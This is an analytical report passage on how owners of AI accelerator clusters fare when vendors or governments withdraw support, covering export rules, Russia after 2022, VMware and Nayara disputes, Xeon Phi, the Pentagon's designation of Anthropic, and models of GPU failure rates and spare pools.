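The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States or with an ultimate parent there, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian owner may need a licence to buy used accelerators from another company in Malaysia. Most licence exceptions are unavailable, although National Law Review notes that several remain available in some circumstances. A Malaysian owner can ask its server maker whether the RPL exception still covers warranty replacements.

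The United Arab Emirates has a separate licence requirement, which exempts certain approved companies. Owners in Europe can generally keep buying American chips for ordinary customers, according to Katten.

Nvidia soon went further than the rule seemed to require. In late November it told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers that Nvidia wouldn't allow the shipments. The newspaper's three sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

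The report mentions only servers, so it's unclear whether Nvidia also stopped the supply of spare parts. Owners in the region have reason to worry, because they often get replacement accelerators from the same server makers. It's also unclear whether Nvidia made an exception for American companies, which don't need the new licence.

The pause suggests that when a rule is new and the penalties are high, a vendor may cut off lawful customers along with unlawful ones until it can tell them apart. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though some of that came from sales in Taiwan and China. It still stopped the shipments within about a week of a rule that allows companies to apply for licences. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply.

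Lenders can react just as quickly. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to provide computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the disruption, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. An owner could therefore run out of money while it is still building its cluster.

### A developer's own cluster in the United States

These export rules don't by themselves apply to a US developer's domestic cluster. Installing a chip in Texas isn't an export, and neither is Nvidia's delivery of a driver or replacement part there. National Law Review concludes that section 744.24 doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, even if the customers are Chinese. The government would need some other legal power or a new law to make Nvidia stop supporting a law-abiding American developer's domestic cluster.

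The developer would lose this protection if it put a cluster abroad. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, although a developer that used all the computing power for its own models would be unlikely to exceed the limit. Its suppliers would still have to ask who used the machines.

Export law can affect a domestic cluster in smaller ways. Sharing controlled technical information or source code with a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export. Nvidia might therefore refuse to give a confidential repair document to some of the developer's engineers. American permanent residents are exempt from this restriction. It also doesn't apply to ordinary compiled software, so it shouldn't stop the developer from installing a driver.

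The government could also delay repairs without meaning to. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require suppliers to fill defence orders first. If the armed forces urgently needed accelerators, a developer might wait months for its spares even though its support contract was still in force.

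## Past withdrawals of support and how owners coped

The closest case to vendors withdrawing support from the owner of an AI cluster is Russia in 2022, when most of the Western companies that had equipped the country's data centres stopped serving them within a few months. The companies' customers kept the Nvidia accelerators they already had.

### Russia since 2022

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and closed its office there in October. Cisco also stopped selling there in March and announced in June that it would leave for good. Dell ended its Russian operations in August. New machines stopped arriving almost at once, while local engineers and service contracts disappeared over about half a year. Owners couldn't count on buying leftover stock either. According to Russian state media, Cisco destroyed about $23 million of spare parts and other equipment as it closed its business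 there.

Tom's Hardware's *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports that seven of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were Russian, and that all seven used older Nvidia GPUs. The search company Yandex owned three, Sberbank two, and Moscow State University and the telephone company MTS one each. Yandex's Chervonenkis was the fastest, in 27th place. Its speed of 21.53 petaflops fits 1,592 A100s, or about 200 servers, rather than the 1,592 servers that Tom's Hardware reports.

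That ranking dates from 2023, more than a year after the vendors left, but it doesn't prove that the machines were intact, because an owner submits a test result once and can keep its place for years without repeating the test. The large language models that Yandex and Sberbank released in the spring of 2023 are better evidence, because releasing them would have been very hard if the companies' clusters had stopped when Nvidia left.

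Russian users could also still get some of Nvidia's software. Driver downloads were still working two and a half years after Nvidia stopped its sales. On 23 October 2024, people in Russia and Belarus found that a firewall was blocking the downloads, both on Nvidia's website and in its GeForce Experience program, but they worked again the next day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributes the block to a technical error. The incident concerned consumer cards and laptops, and is not evidence about access to Nvidia's enterprise portal. That portal requires an account, so server firmware and vGPU licence files may have been much harder to get.

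Owners can also get updates through an intermediary. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian IT Sector Effectively Serves the Kremlin Despite Sanctions* describes how Russian weapons factories do this for imported machinery. A company in a third country buys the machine, sends it on to Russia and asks the seller for software updates as if it were still the user. Some machines contain GPS receivers that would reveal the move, and some Russian buyers hire specialists to disable them. An accelerator owner could try this with firmware, but the intermediary would be breaking export law, and the vendor would stop the updates as soon as it found out.

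Replacements and new accelerators came through smugglers. According to an investigation by the Russian outlet T-invariant, reported in The Insider's *Moscow State University’s new supercomputer, controlled by Putin’s daughter*, the builders of the university's newer machine, MSU-270, used Nvidia chips from grey-market importers. VTB, the state-controlled bank that finances the university's AI work, has been switching to Chinese GPUs since March 2026. It may have found smuggled Nvidia chips too scarce, expensive or risky, or it may have followed government policy.

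By 2025 Russia was plainly short of hardware, mainly new machines. Six Russian supercomputer centres decided to pool their resources, and Tom's Hardware's *Six Russian supercomputer centers pool resources to tackle modern scientific workloads* says that Russian institutions probably can't smuggle in enough hardware to modernise. bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) cites a report in the newspaper Kommersant that limited computing power was holding the industry back. Industry leaders estimated that they were about six months behind foreign competitors, though they had reason to understate the gap.

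None of this shows how many of the A100s from before 2022 still work. Centres may have pooled their machines because the old ones were wearing out, but they would also pool working machines if they couldn't buy more.

Owners of more specialised equipment seem to have had a harder time. After the United States restricted the Russian chipmaker Angstrem in 2016, the company found it much harder to get its foreign production equipment serviced (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). A chip factory's machines need regular work by people who know that exact model. Accelerators mostly just need replacing when they fail, and it is easier to smuggle in a replacement than to bring in a service engineer.

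Russia's experience applies fairly directly to an owner with a few thousand A100s or H100s, a friendly government and neighbours willing to resell. It applies less well to a cluster of 100,000, which would need more spare parts than smugglers might manage to supply. A 2 percent spare pool for such a cluster would be 2,000 accelerators, more than Yandex's largest machine had. The Russian experience also doesn't cover liquid-cooled racks like the GB200, which no Russian owner had when the vendors left.

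### VMware's perpetual licences

The most useful court cases about lost support concern software. In November 2023, Broadcom bought VMware, which makes a hypervisor that some clusters with vGPU depend on. Broadcom then stopped selling perpetual licences and separate support contracts and instead offered subscriptions to bundles of products at higher prices, according to Addleshaw Goddard's (2025) account of a lawsuit by the British supermarket chain Tesco.

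Customers that already had perpetual licences could keep running the software after their support ended, but they lost technical help and updates. In practice this froze their software, whether or not they had planned for it. Techzine reports that customers without an active support contract had trouble getting patches.

AT&T, the American telephone company, sued Broadcom in August 2024, claiming that its contract gave it an option to extend support for VMware's software. It said it used the software to run about 75,000 virtual machines on some 8,600 servers, and it also complained of a 1,050 percent price increase. Broadcom agreed to continue support for some weeks while the case went on, and the companies settled in November (Rack2Cloud, 2026) on terms they kept private. The case therefore produced no ruling that another owner could rely on, but it showed that a large customer can gain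 time by going to court.

Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways, had used VMware for more than fifteen years. It had perpetual licences and bought support through a reseller, three years at a time. ITdaily's *Court imposes penalty on Broadcom* reports that Broadcom's new offer would have cost the agency 85 percent more. In March 2025 the agency told Broadcom that it would move to other software over two to three years. According to GIXtools' *A timeline of Broadcom/VMware and Siemens licensing dispute*, the agency offered €2.2 million a year for support in the meantime, and Broadcom refused within five days.

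Rijkswaterstaat sued Broadcom in April and won on 27 June. The judge ordered Broadcom to provide updates, security fixes and technical help for up to two years, at €1.8 million a year, which was less than the agency had offered. Broadcom would have to pay €250,000 for each day it refused, up to €25 million.

Techzine's *Court orders VMware to provide support to Dutch ministry* attributes the order to a duty of care that Broadcom owed the agency Rijkswaterstaat. The agency couldn't arrange its own support because Broadcom hadn't provided the source code. An owner of Nvidia accelerators could make the same argument about signed firmware, at least in a Dutch court. But the ruling was preliminary, meant to prevent harm while the agency moved to another product, and it gave the agency no right to stay with VMware indefinitely.

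T-Mobile won continued VMware support in a New York court because it had negotiated an option to extend it. Licenseware's *VMware Exit Support Is a Priced Option, Not a Renewal* (2026) describes T-Mobile's August 2023 order, which included perpetual licences, two years of support and an option to buy a third year for about $5.3 million. When Broadcom refused to honour the option, T-Mobile sued and got an injunction, which an appeals court upheld in April 2026. Licenseware is a company blog with a product to sell, but the lesson is sound, because a priced renewal option gives a judge specific terms to enforce.

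These owners had three advantages that the owner of an AI cluster might lack. Broadcom was already writing patches for other customers, so the courts only had to make it share them. A court that ordered Nvidia to keep replacing accelerators would make it give up valuable goods every month. Broadcom was also free to sell, while a vendor under an export ban would risk prosecution at home if it obeyed a foreign court. And Rijkswaterstaat could move to another hypervisor on the same servers, whereas an owner that wants to leave Nvidia has to buy new accelerators.

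### Nayara Energy's two days without email

Broadcom's customers had months to argue, but Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost its Microsoft services without any such delay. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Rediff (2025) dates Microsoft's suspension to 28 July. Nayara argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

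When Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, employees lost Outlook email and Teams. In a statement carried by The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data and to products it had fully paid for. Microsoft could cut off the service despite the paid licence because the software and data were on its computers.

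Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court while turning to the Indian internet company Rediff for temporary email. (Rediff also runs the news site that reported the dispute.) Microsoft restored full access at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing. The company claimed that the court had disposed of the case in its favour, but Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara withdrew its petition once the services were back. No judge decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them.

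Nayara cut production at its refinery, which can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2025) attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts after the sanctions, rather than to the loss of email.

Like the refinery, an AI developer with its own accelerators would still have running machines, but it could lose access within a morning to a licence server, scheduler or firmware portal hosted by the vendor. If it lost its email on the same day, its engineers would find it harder to organise a response, so it should keep repair manuals and contact lists on its own computers.

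### Intel's Xeon Phi

Sometimes a maker discontinues a product for all customers, as Intel did with Xeon Phi, a family of chips with dozens of small processor cores that it sold to scientific computing centres as an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. The first version was a card for an ordinary server, and the second could also run a server by itself. Intel cancelled the next generation in 2017, took final orders for most of the existing models in August 2018 and filled the last of those orders in July 2019.

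One of the largest owners was the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California, whose Cori supercomputer had more than 9,600 Xeon Phi servers. The centre ran Cori until May 2023, almost five years after those final orders, and by then had a newer machine with Nvidia GPUs to replace it. Cori's seven years in service are normal for a supercomputer, so the end of the product line doesn't seem to have shortened its life.

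Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, suffered more when Intel cancelled the Xeon Phi generation planned for Aurora, a supercomputer the lab had ordered for 2018. Intel offered a redesigned machine with GPUs instead. After further delays to Intel's chips, the installation was finished in 2023, five years late.

Software support ended gradually. The Linux developers removed the drivers for the card version from the kernel in 2020. In 2025 the developers of GCC, the main open-source compiler, removed the option to produce programs tuned for Xeon Phi. An owner could still use an older kernel and compiler, but scientists who had spent years adapting their programs to the chip had to adapt them again for other hardware.

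An early export ban also cut off supplies of Xeon Phi. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying more of the cards for an upgrade to China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which already contained 48,000 of them. Its owner kept the old cards in use and later replaced them with a Chinese accelerator, Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine entered the world ranking in 2018 with almost twice its earlier speed. The replacement took about three years and a national chip programme, and few private developers have that much time or such a programme.

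Cori's owner had a year's warning, a last chance to buy parts, and a supplier that kept servicing the machine. If Nvidia ended the H100 line, its customers could expect something similar. A developer that Nvidia or a government had singled out for a loss of support would get none of these.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can also try to cut an AI developer off from its suppliers without restricting the developer's hardware. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Pentagon) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

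Taken literally, this covered almost every company an AI developer depends on. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Dell and Nvidia all have military contracts. A company would have had to give up either its Pentagon business or Anthropic's, even if its work for Anthropic had no connection with defence.

The formal documents that followed were much narrower. They barred Anthropic from supplying products for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. A 5 March memorandum required the department to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the notice applied only to Claude's use as a "direct part of" military contracts, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). None of these documents required a supplier to stop selling Anthropic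 chips or computing time.

Companies reacted differently in the first week. Lockheed Martin said it would follow the government's direction and look for other language models. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports that Google and Amazon took the same view. All three continued to sell Claude to other customers, which Hegseth had forbidden in his post. They evidently judged that the post went further than the law and that they could risk waiting. A small parts supplier that earned most of its money from the Pentagon might have decided otherwise, and several law firms sent clients alerts suggesting that military contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

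Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all commercial activity, according to the court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused a law aimed at sabotage. She also issued a permanent injunction, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

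On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority applied the word to restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, whatever the company's motives. In her dissent, quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress had meant to stop foreign sabotage, and that a contractor would now have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

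Military contractors therefore still have to keep Claude out of their work for the department, but they may do other business with Anthropic. The company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

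The department also feared a vendor's withdrawal, and one of its officials wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In court in California, Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems, and the government didn't rebut it. The D.C. Circuit worried instead that restrictions trained into a model might make a defence system fail when the military needed it. Accelerator owners have the same worry about restrictions in new drivers and firmware.

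### What reaches the public record

The table compares the five cases. Its last column shows how closely each owner's position resembled that of a developer with its own AI cluster.

| Case | What ended, and how fast | What stopped working | What the owner did | Resemblance to an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, from 2022 | Sales within weeks; local service over about six months | No sudden stop is known; upgrades became scarce | Used public downloads, smugglers and Chinese chips | Close for older accelerators, weaker for whole racks |
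| VMware, from 2023 | Separate support, as each contract ended | Nothing at first; patches became hard to get | Sued, settled or changed software | Close for software, weak for parts |
| Nayara, 2025 | Hosted services, at once | Email, Teams and access to stored data | Sued and found another email provider | Close only for what the vendor hosts |
| Xeon Phi, from 2017 | New chips, with about a year's notice | Nothing at first; new software later dropped the chip | Used the machines for their normal life | Close for hardware, but the vendor kept helping |
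| Anthropic, 2026 | Military use of Claude, over 180 days; a wider ban on suppliers failed in court | Claude in military work; no loss of computing is known | Sued, while large suppliers stayed | Shows how a government might start a withdrawal |

The vendor's departure did not stop installed accelerators from working in any of these cases. People who got around a withdrawal may be more willing to talk about it than people who failed, but the reverse is also possible.

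Some successful workarounds must be missing from the record, because owners that get around sanctions have good reason to keep quiet. A Russian bank that named its source of A100s would lose it, and the intermediary might go to prison. The public learned about the chips in MSU-270 from investigative journalists, not from the university.

Owners may also hide failures out of embarrassment. A state-owned company in Russia is unlikely to announce that a third of its accelerators are dead, and a supercomputer can keep its place in the world ranking with many of its servers switched off. Repairers have a similar bias. The Shenzhen firms told reporters how many accelerators they could repair but not how many they had failed to fix.

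Companies that sue tend to exaggerate the harm. To get an urgent court order, a company must convince a judge that it will suffer badly without one, so AT&T and Nayara both had reason to describe their situation as an emergency. Rack2Cloud lists six VMware disputes, which involve a tiny share of VMware's customers. Other customers paid the higher price, moved to another product or went on without patches, and hardly any of them made the news.

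These biases matter less for a sudden stop than for slow decline. If thousands of Russian accelerators had shut down in the same week of 2022, Yandex's and Sberbank's customers would have noticed, and Nvidia's competitors would have publicized it. It's therefore fairly safe to conclude that accelerators of that generation didn't suddenly stop working en masse. But if a cluster lost 5 percent of its accelerators every year, the loss could go unnoticed for a long time. To measure it, an outsider would need the owner's count of working accelerators for each year since the withdrawal, and no Russian owner is known to have published one.

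## How long a cluster could run without its vendors

Without such a count, an outsider has to use failures in clusters that still had their vendors' help to estimate how fast a cluster would shrink without it. Published figures range from less than 0.5 percent to 9 percent of accelerators a year, mainly because operators count different things. Most count every fault that stops a job, and few count the accelerators that failed permanently, which is what an owner would need to know after a withdrawal.

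### Which faults destroy an accelerator

Meta's 54-day Llama 3.1 training run on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. GPU faults caused 148 of the 419 interruptions, and GPU memory faults caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a GPU, the cluster would have lost GPUs at a rate of about 9 percent a year. That rate overstates permanent losses, because many GPUs that stop a job work normally again after a reset.

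Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give newer figures for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23 percent of interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused 7 percent. If each server holds eight GPUs, those two kinds of fault affected about 3 percent of the GPUs a year. That is a third of the rate in the Llama run, even though it also includes repairable faults.

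Even 3 percent probably overstates the permanent loss, because one bad machine can stop a job repeatedly. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. But Meta attributes part of the improvement to removing faulty GPUs quickly, and an owner that couldn't replace them might have to keep using some.

Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. It would fail every 50 minutes at the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job. If the mix of faults stayed the same, the 18-minute estimate would again imply a GPU and memory fault rate of about 9 percent a year. An owner can therefore still use 9 percent as a cautious planning figure.

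*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) counts GPU replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, covering 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, but Delta's staff replaced only four, all because they wouldn't start. The H100s had 1,821 errors, and the staff replaced two because of memory faults. Excluding failures that could be repaired, the annual failure rate was about 0.4 percent for the A100s and 0.8 percent for the H100s.

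Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. Two H100 replacements in 146 days would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Delta's accelerators were also under less strain than those of a company that trains large models. They were busy about half the time, liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C, and three-quarters of the jobs used a single GPU. The count also excludes faulty hardware that staff replaced during an earlier testing period.

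An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), found GPU memory to be over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. It covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days, but 400 of them were A40s, a less powerful model, and the 320 H100s were still new. The later version, with more H100 data, found that memory, which an owner can't replace, was the H100's weak point.

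The two versions also differ on how many extra GPUs an operator needs. The estimate was 5 to 20 percent in the earlier version and 5 percent in the later one. Both figures are for keeping a large job running while staff reset or repair GPUs that will soon be back, so they don't show how many spares an owner would need if it couldn't get replacements.

Another figure common in papers on reliability is that 2 to 5 percent of servers have hardware failures each month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure and cites IBM's paper on its Vela cluster, *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024). But IBM reported that about 2 percent of its servers crashed in an average month and 5 percent in the worst. These were whole servers, each with eight GPUs, and IBM returned many of them to use.

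A crash at IBM could still be serious, because the main cause was a failure of the board that holds all eight of a server's GPUs, which the vendor usually had to repair. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules. IBM would lose 3 percent of its GPUs a year if each crash permanently disabled one GPU, and about 24 percent if each disabled a whole server.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | Share of accelerators per year |
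|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | GPU and memory faults that stopped the job | 9% |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | GPU and memory faults that stopped the job | 3% |
| IBM's Vela | Server crashes, if each cost one GPU | 3% |
| Delta, 608 H100s | GPUs that staff replaced | 0.8% |
| Delta, 448 A100s | GPUs that staff replaced | 0.4% |

After the first few months, an owner seems most likely to lose 1 to 3 percent of its H100s permanently each year. New hardware fails more often. On Delta, critical errors were about ten times as frequent during testing as in normal operation. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring problems. *SIGMA* (2025) also reports frequent disruptions on newly deployed accelerators. An owner that lost its vendors during those first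 months would struggle to replace faulty parts when it had the most of them.

### The record of rack-scale systems

Operators have published much less about Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (August 2025) wrote that nobody had yet done a large training run on the GB200 NVL72. The copper backplane, which carries NVLink traffic between the trays, was still unreliable after long testing. Operators also complained that Nvidia's tools for finding backplane faults weren't good enough.

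Patel and Nishball expected the racks to improve quickly, and their account is now more than a year old. But operators of these racks don't seem to have published how many accelerators they lose permanently. A buyer should ask for that figure before deciding how many spares to order.

One fault in a rack can affect many accelerators. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes how each accelerator in a GB300 NVL72 connects to all 18 switch chips, which sit in nine trays. If one switch tray failed and the rack could still run, all 72 accelerators would lose a ninth of their NVLink capacity. If the rack couldn't run, the owner couldn't use any of the 72 working accelerators until it found another tray.

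Google designed its TPU clusters so that a fault affects a smaller group of chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes blocks of 64 chips joined by optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light. The switches can connect any set of blocks, wherever they are in the building. A full Ironwood system has 9,216 chips in 144 blocks. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks spare, about 11 percent of the total. If a whole block failed, the owner could replace it with a spare without moving any hardware.

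### A model of the decline

The simplest way to estimate how a cluster shrinks is to assume that it loses the same share of its remaining accelerators every year:

N(t) = N0·e^(−λt)

N0 is the number of working accelerators on the day of the withdrawal, and N(t) is the number left after t years. λ is the yearly rate of permanent loss, and e is a constant of about 2.718. The formula assumes that an accelerator's chance of failing stays the same as it ages and that accelerators fail independently of each other.

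Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers of eight and loses 9 percent a year (λ = 0.09). After one year it has 100,000 × e^(−0.09), or about 91,000, and after three years about 76,000.

These totals count every working accelerator, including those in servers where another has failed. If the owner's programs need all eight accelerators in a server, and nobody moves accelerators between servers, the cluster declines much faster. The chance that all eight are working is e^(−8λt). After one year, about 6,100 servers, or 49 percent, are intact. The other 6,400 contain more than 42,000 working accelerators that the owner can't use.

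The table repeats the calculation at other rates. The 1 percent rate is slightly above Delta's results, and 3 percent matches Meta's newer figure. The 20 percent rate is close to what IBM would have lost if every crashed server had stayed out of use.

| Permanent loss per year | Working after 1 year | Working after 3 years | Working after 5 years | Servers intact after 1 year, if no parts move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
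| 1% | 99,000 | 97,000 | 95,000 | 92% |
| 3% | 97,000 | 91,000 | 86,000 | 79% |
| 9% | 91,000 | 76,000 | 64,000 | 49% |
| 20% | 82,000 | 55,000 | 37,000 | 20% |

At the failure rates that seem most likely for H100s, the owner would still have at least 86,000 working accelerators after five years. Even if 9 percent failed each year, the cluster would take almost eight years to shrink to half its size.

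Moving the parts takes a lot of work. At 9 percent, the owner would strip about 1,100 servers in the first year to complete the others. Even if its technicians always chose the worst servers to strip, they would have to transplant about 6,000 accelerators, or 17 a day. The owner would need several full-time teams and might damage some accelerators. An owner that can't do this work could still use many incomplete servers for programs that need fewer than eight accelerators.

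By the same arithmetic, GB200 racks would lose capacity faster if one failure put a whole tray of four accelerators out of use. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, an owner that started with 100,000 accelerators could use 70,000 after one year and 34,000 after three. At 3 percent, it could use 89,000 after one year and 70,000 after three.

Hardly any rack would keep all 72 accelerators working for long. If 9 percent of accelerators failed each year, about two racks in 1,400 would still have all 72 working after a year. Even at 1 percent, only about half would. An owner should therefore plan jobs that use 64 accelerators per rack, which leaves two of the 18 trays as spares. The two spare trays would last about four months on average at a 9 percent failure rate, and about eleven months at 3 percent.

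### How long spares last

If spare accelerators don't fail on the shelf, the number of years a spare pool lasts is its size as a fraction of the cluster divided by the yearly loss rate. A 5 percent pool at a 9 percent loss rate lasts 0.05 ÷ 0.09 years, or nearly seven months. The 100,000-accelerator cluster would stay at full strength until then and shrink afterward.

| Permanent loss per year | How long 5,000 spares last | Spares needed for three years at full strength |
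|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 years | 3,000 |
| 3% | 20 months | 9,000 |
| 9% | 7 months | 27,000 |
| 20% | 3 months | 60,000 |

These times assume that technicians replace accelerators one at a time. If they could only swap whole servers, 5,000 spares would be 625 servers. At a 9 percent failure rate, about 25 accelerators fail each day, nearly all in different servers, so the pool would run out in 25 days. If an owner had nobody trained to open a server, the spares would last only an eighth as long.

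Patel and Nishball put the price of an H100 server at about $190,000 in August 2025, so 625 spare servers would cost about $119 million. A pool to cover three years at 9 percent a year would cost about $640 million, more than a quarter of the price of the original servers. At 1 percent a year, it would cost about $71 million. About 70 GB200 racks would be equivalent to the 625 servers, and they would cost about $215 million at Patel and Nishball's price of $3.1 million each.

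The owner can save a lot of money by measuring its own loss rate before it buys spares. It would have to record which failed accelerators worked again after a reset, a cleaning or a new cable, and which never did. If 250 of 100,000 were lost for good in a typical month, the rate would be 3 percent a year. RMA records are a good start, though they may include parts the owner could have fixed itself.

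IBM kept about 10 percent of its servers in reserve and refilled the reserve by fixing broken machines or adding new ones. The reserve was enough while repairs continued, but without them, crashes at 2 percent a month would have used it up in about five months. Many owners would not want to pay for a reserve that large.

### What the model leaves out

The formula ignores wear-out, so its results can be far too optimistic over long periods. At a loss of 1 percent a year, half the accelerators would still be working after 69 years, but solder joints crack, fans and power parts wear out, and chips age. Jouppi and colleagues note that an ageing chip can also give wrong answers without stopping, which can damage a model in training without anyone noticing.

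Cui and colleagues found no clear rise or fall in Delta's A100 errors over time, but they had less than two and a half years of data. Industry sources were more pessimistic, telling Reuters that GPUs run for two to five years before they need repair. If every accelerator failed when it was between two and five years old, with failures spread evenly, a new cluster would lose almost none for two years and then a third of its original accelerators in each of the next three. After the first two years, the owner could wrongly conclude that it had enough spares.

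When part of an H100's memory develops a serious fault, the accelerator can switch to one of 512 spare rows, but nobody can add more to a finished chip. The A100 also has 512, although the H100s on Delta have 2.4 times as much memory. Cui and colleagues recorded eight cases in 146 days in which an H100 had no suitable spare row left, and none on the A100s in 895 days.

The formula doesn't count repairable faults, which are far more common than permanent ones. Each repairable fault still reduces the cluster's output by taking an accelerator out of use for a while. On Delta, a typical repair took less than an hour for an A100 server and just over two hours for an H100 server, and servers were available more than 99 percent of the time. Without a vendor, repairs would take longer and some faults would never be diagnosed.

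Diagnosis matters because one slow server can slow a whole job. On a 768-GPU training run at IBM, a power fault made one server cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, and every step of the job took almost three times as long. IBM's engineers had to check 96 servers to find it. Meta has since built software that finds the server slowing a job. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate faults, it identified the correct server 97.8 percent of the time. An owner that has such a tool before its vendor withdraws would depend much less on the vendor's engineers.

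The formula also treats failures as independent, although some parts serve many accelerators. A cracked baseboard can idle eight accelerators, a failed backplane 72, and a failed coolant distribution unit several hundred. A design fault could affect thousands in the same month. An owner that expects to lose an average of 250 accelerators a month should therefore be ready to lose 1,000 in a bad one. *AIReSim* (2026) describes a simulator that follows a cluster's failures and repairs one by one, which is useful when failures don't follow a simple formula. An owner could use such a simulator with its own failure records to estimate how many spares it needs.

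Finally, a working accelerator may no longer suit the owner's work. An owner with frozen software also misses later gains in speed. Patel and Nishball found that Nvidia's software updates raised the speed of one training benchmark on 128 H100s by 57 percent during 2024. A cluster whose software was frozen at the start of that year would have fallen as far behind an updated one as if it had lost 9 percent of its hardware a year for five years. The gains don't continue for ever, and a benchmark with a smaller model improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025.

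### Finishing a training run

A training run under way when a vendor withdraws should be able to finish. At a 9 percent yearly loss, a 100,000-accelerator cluster would lose about 1,300 accelerators in 54 days, the length of Meta's Llama run. A 5 percent spare pool would cover that almost four times over. Over six months the cluster would lose about 4,400, which the pool would just cover.

The owner would have more trouble if its technicians couldn't move accelerators between servers. About a tenth of the servers would then have at least one dead accelerator by the end of the 54 days. The developer could set up the job to use only 85 or 90 percent of the cluster from the start and keep the rest as spares. The run would take a little longer but be far less likely to stall.

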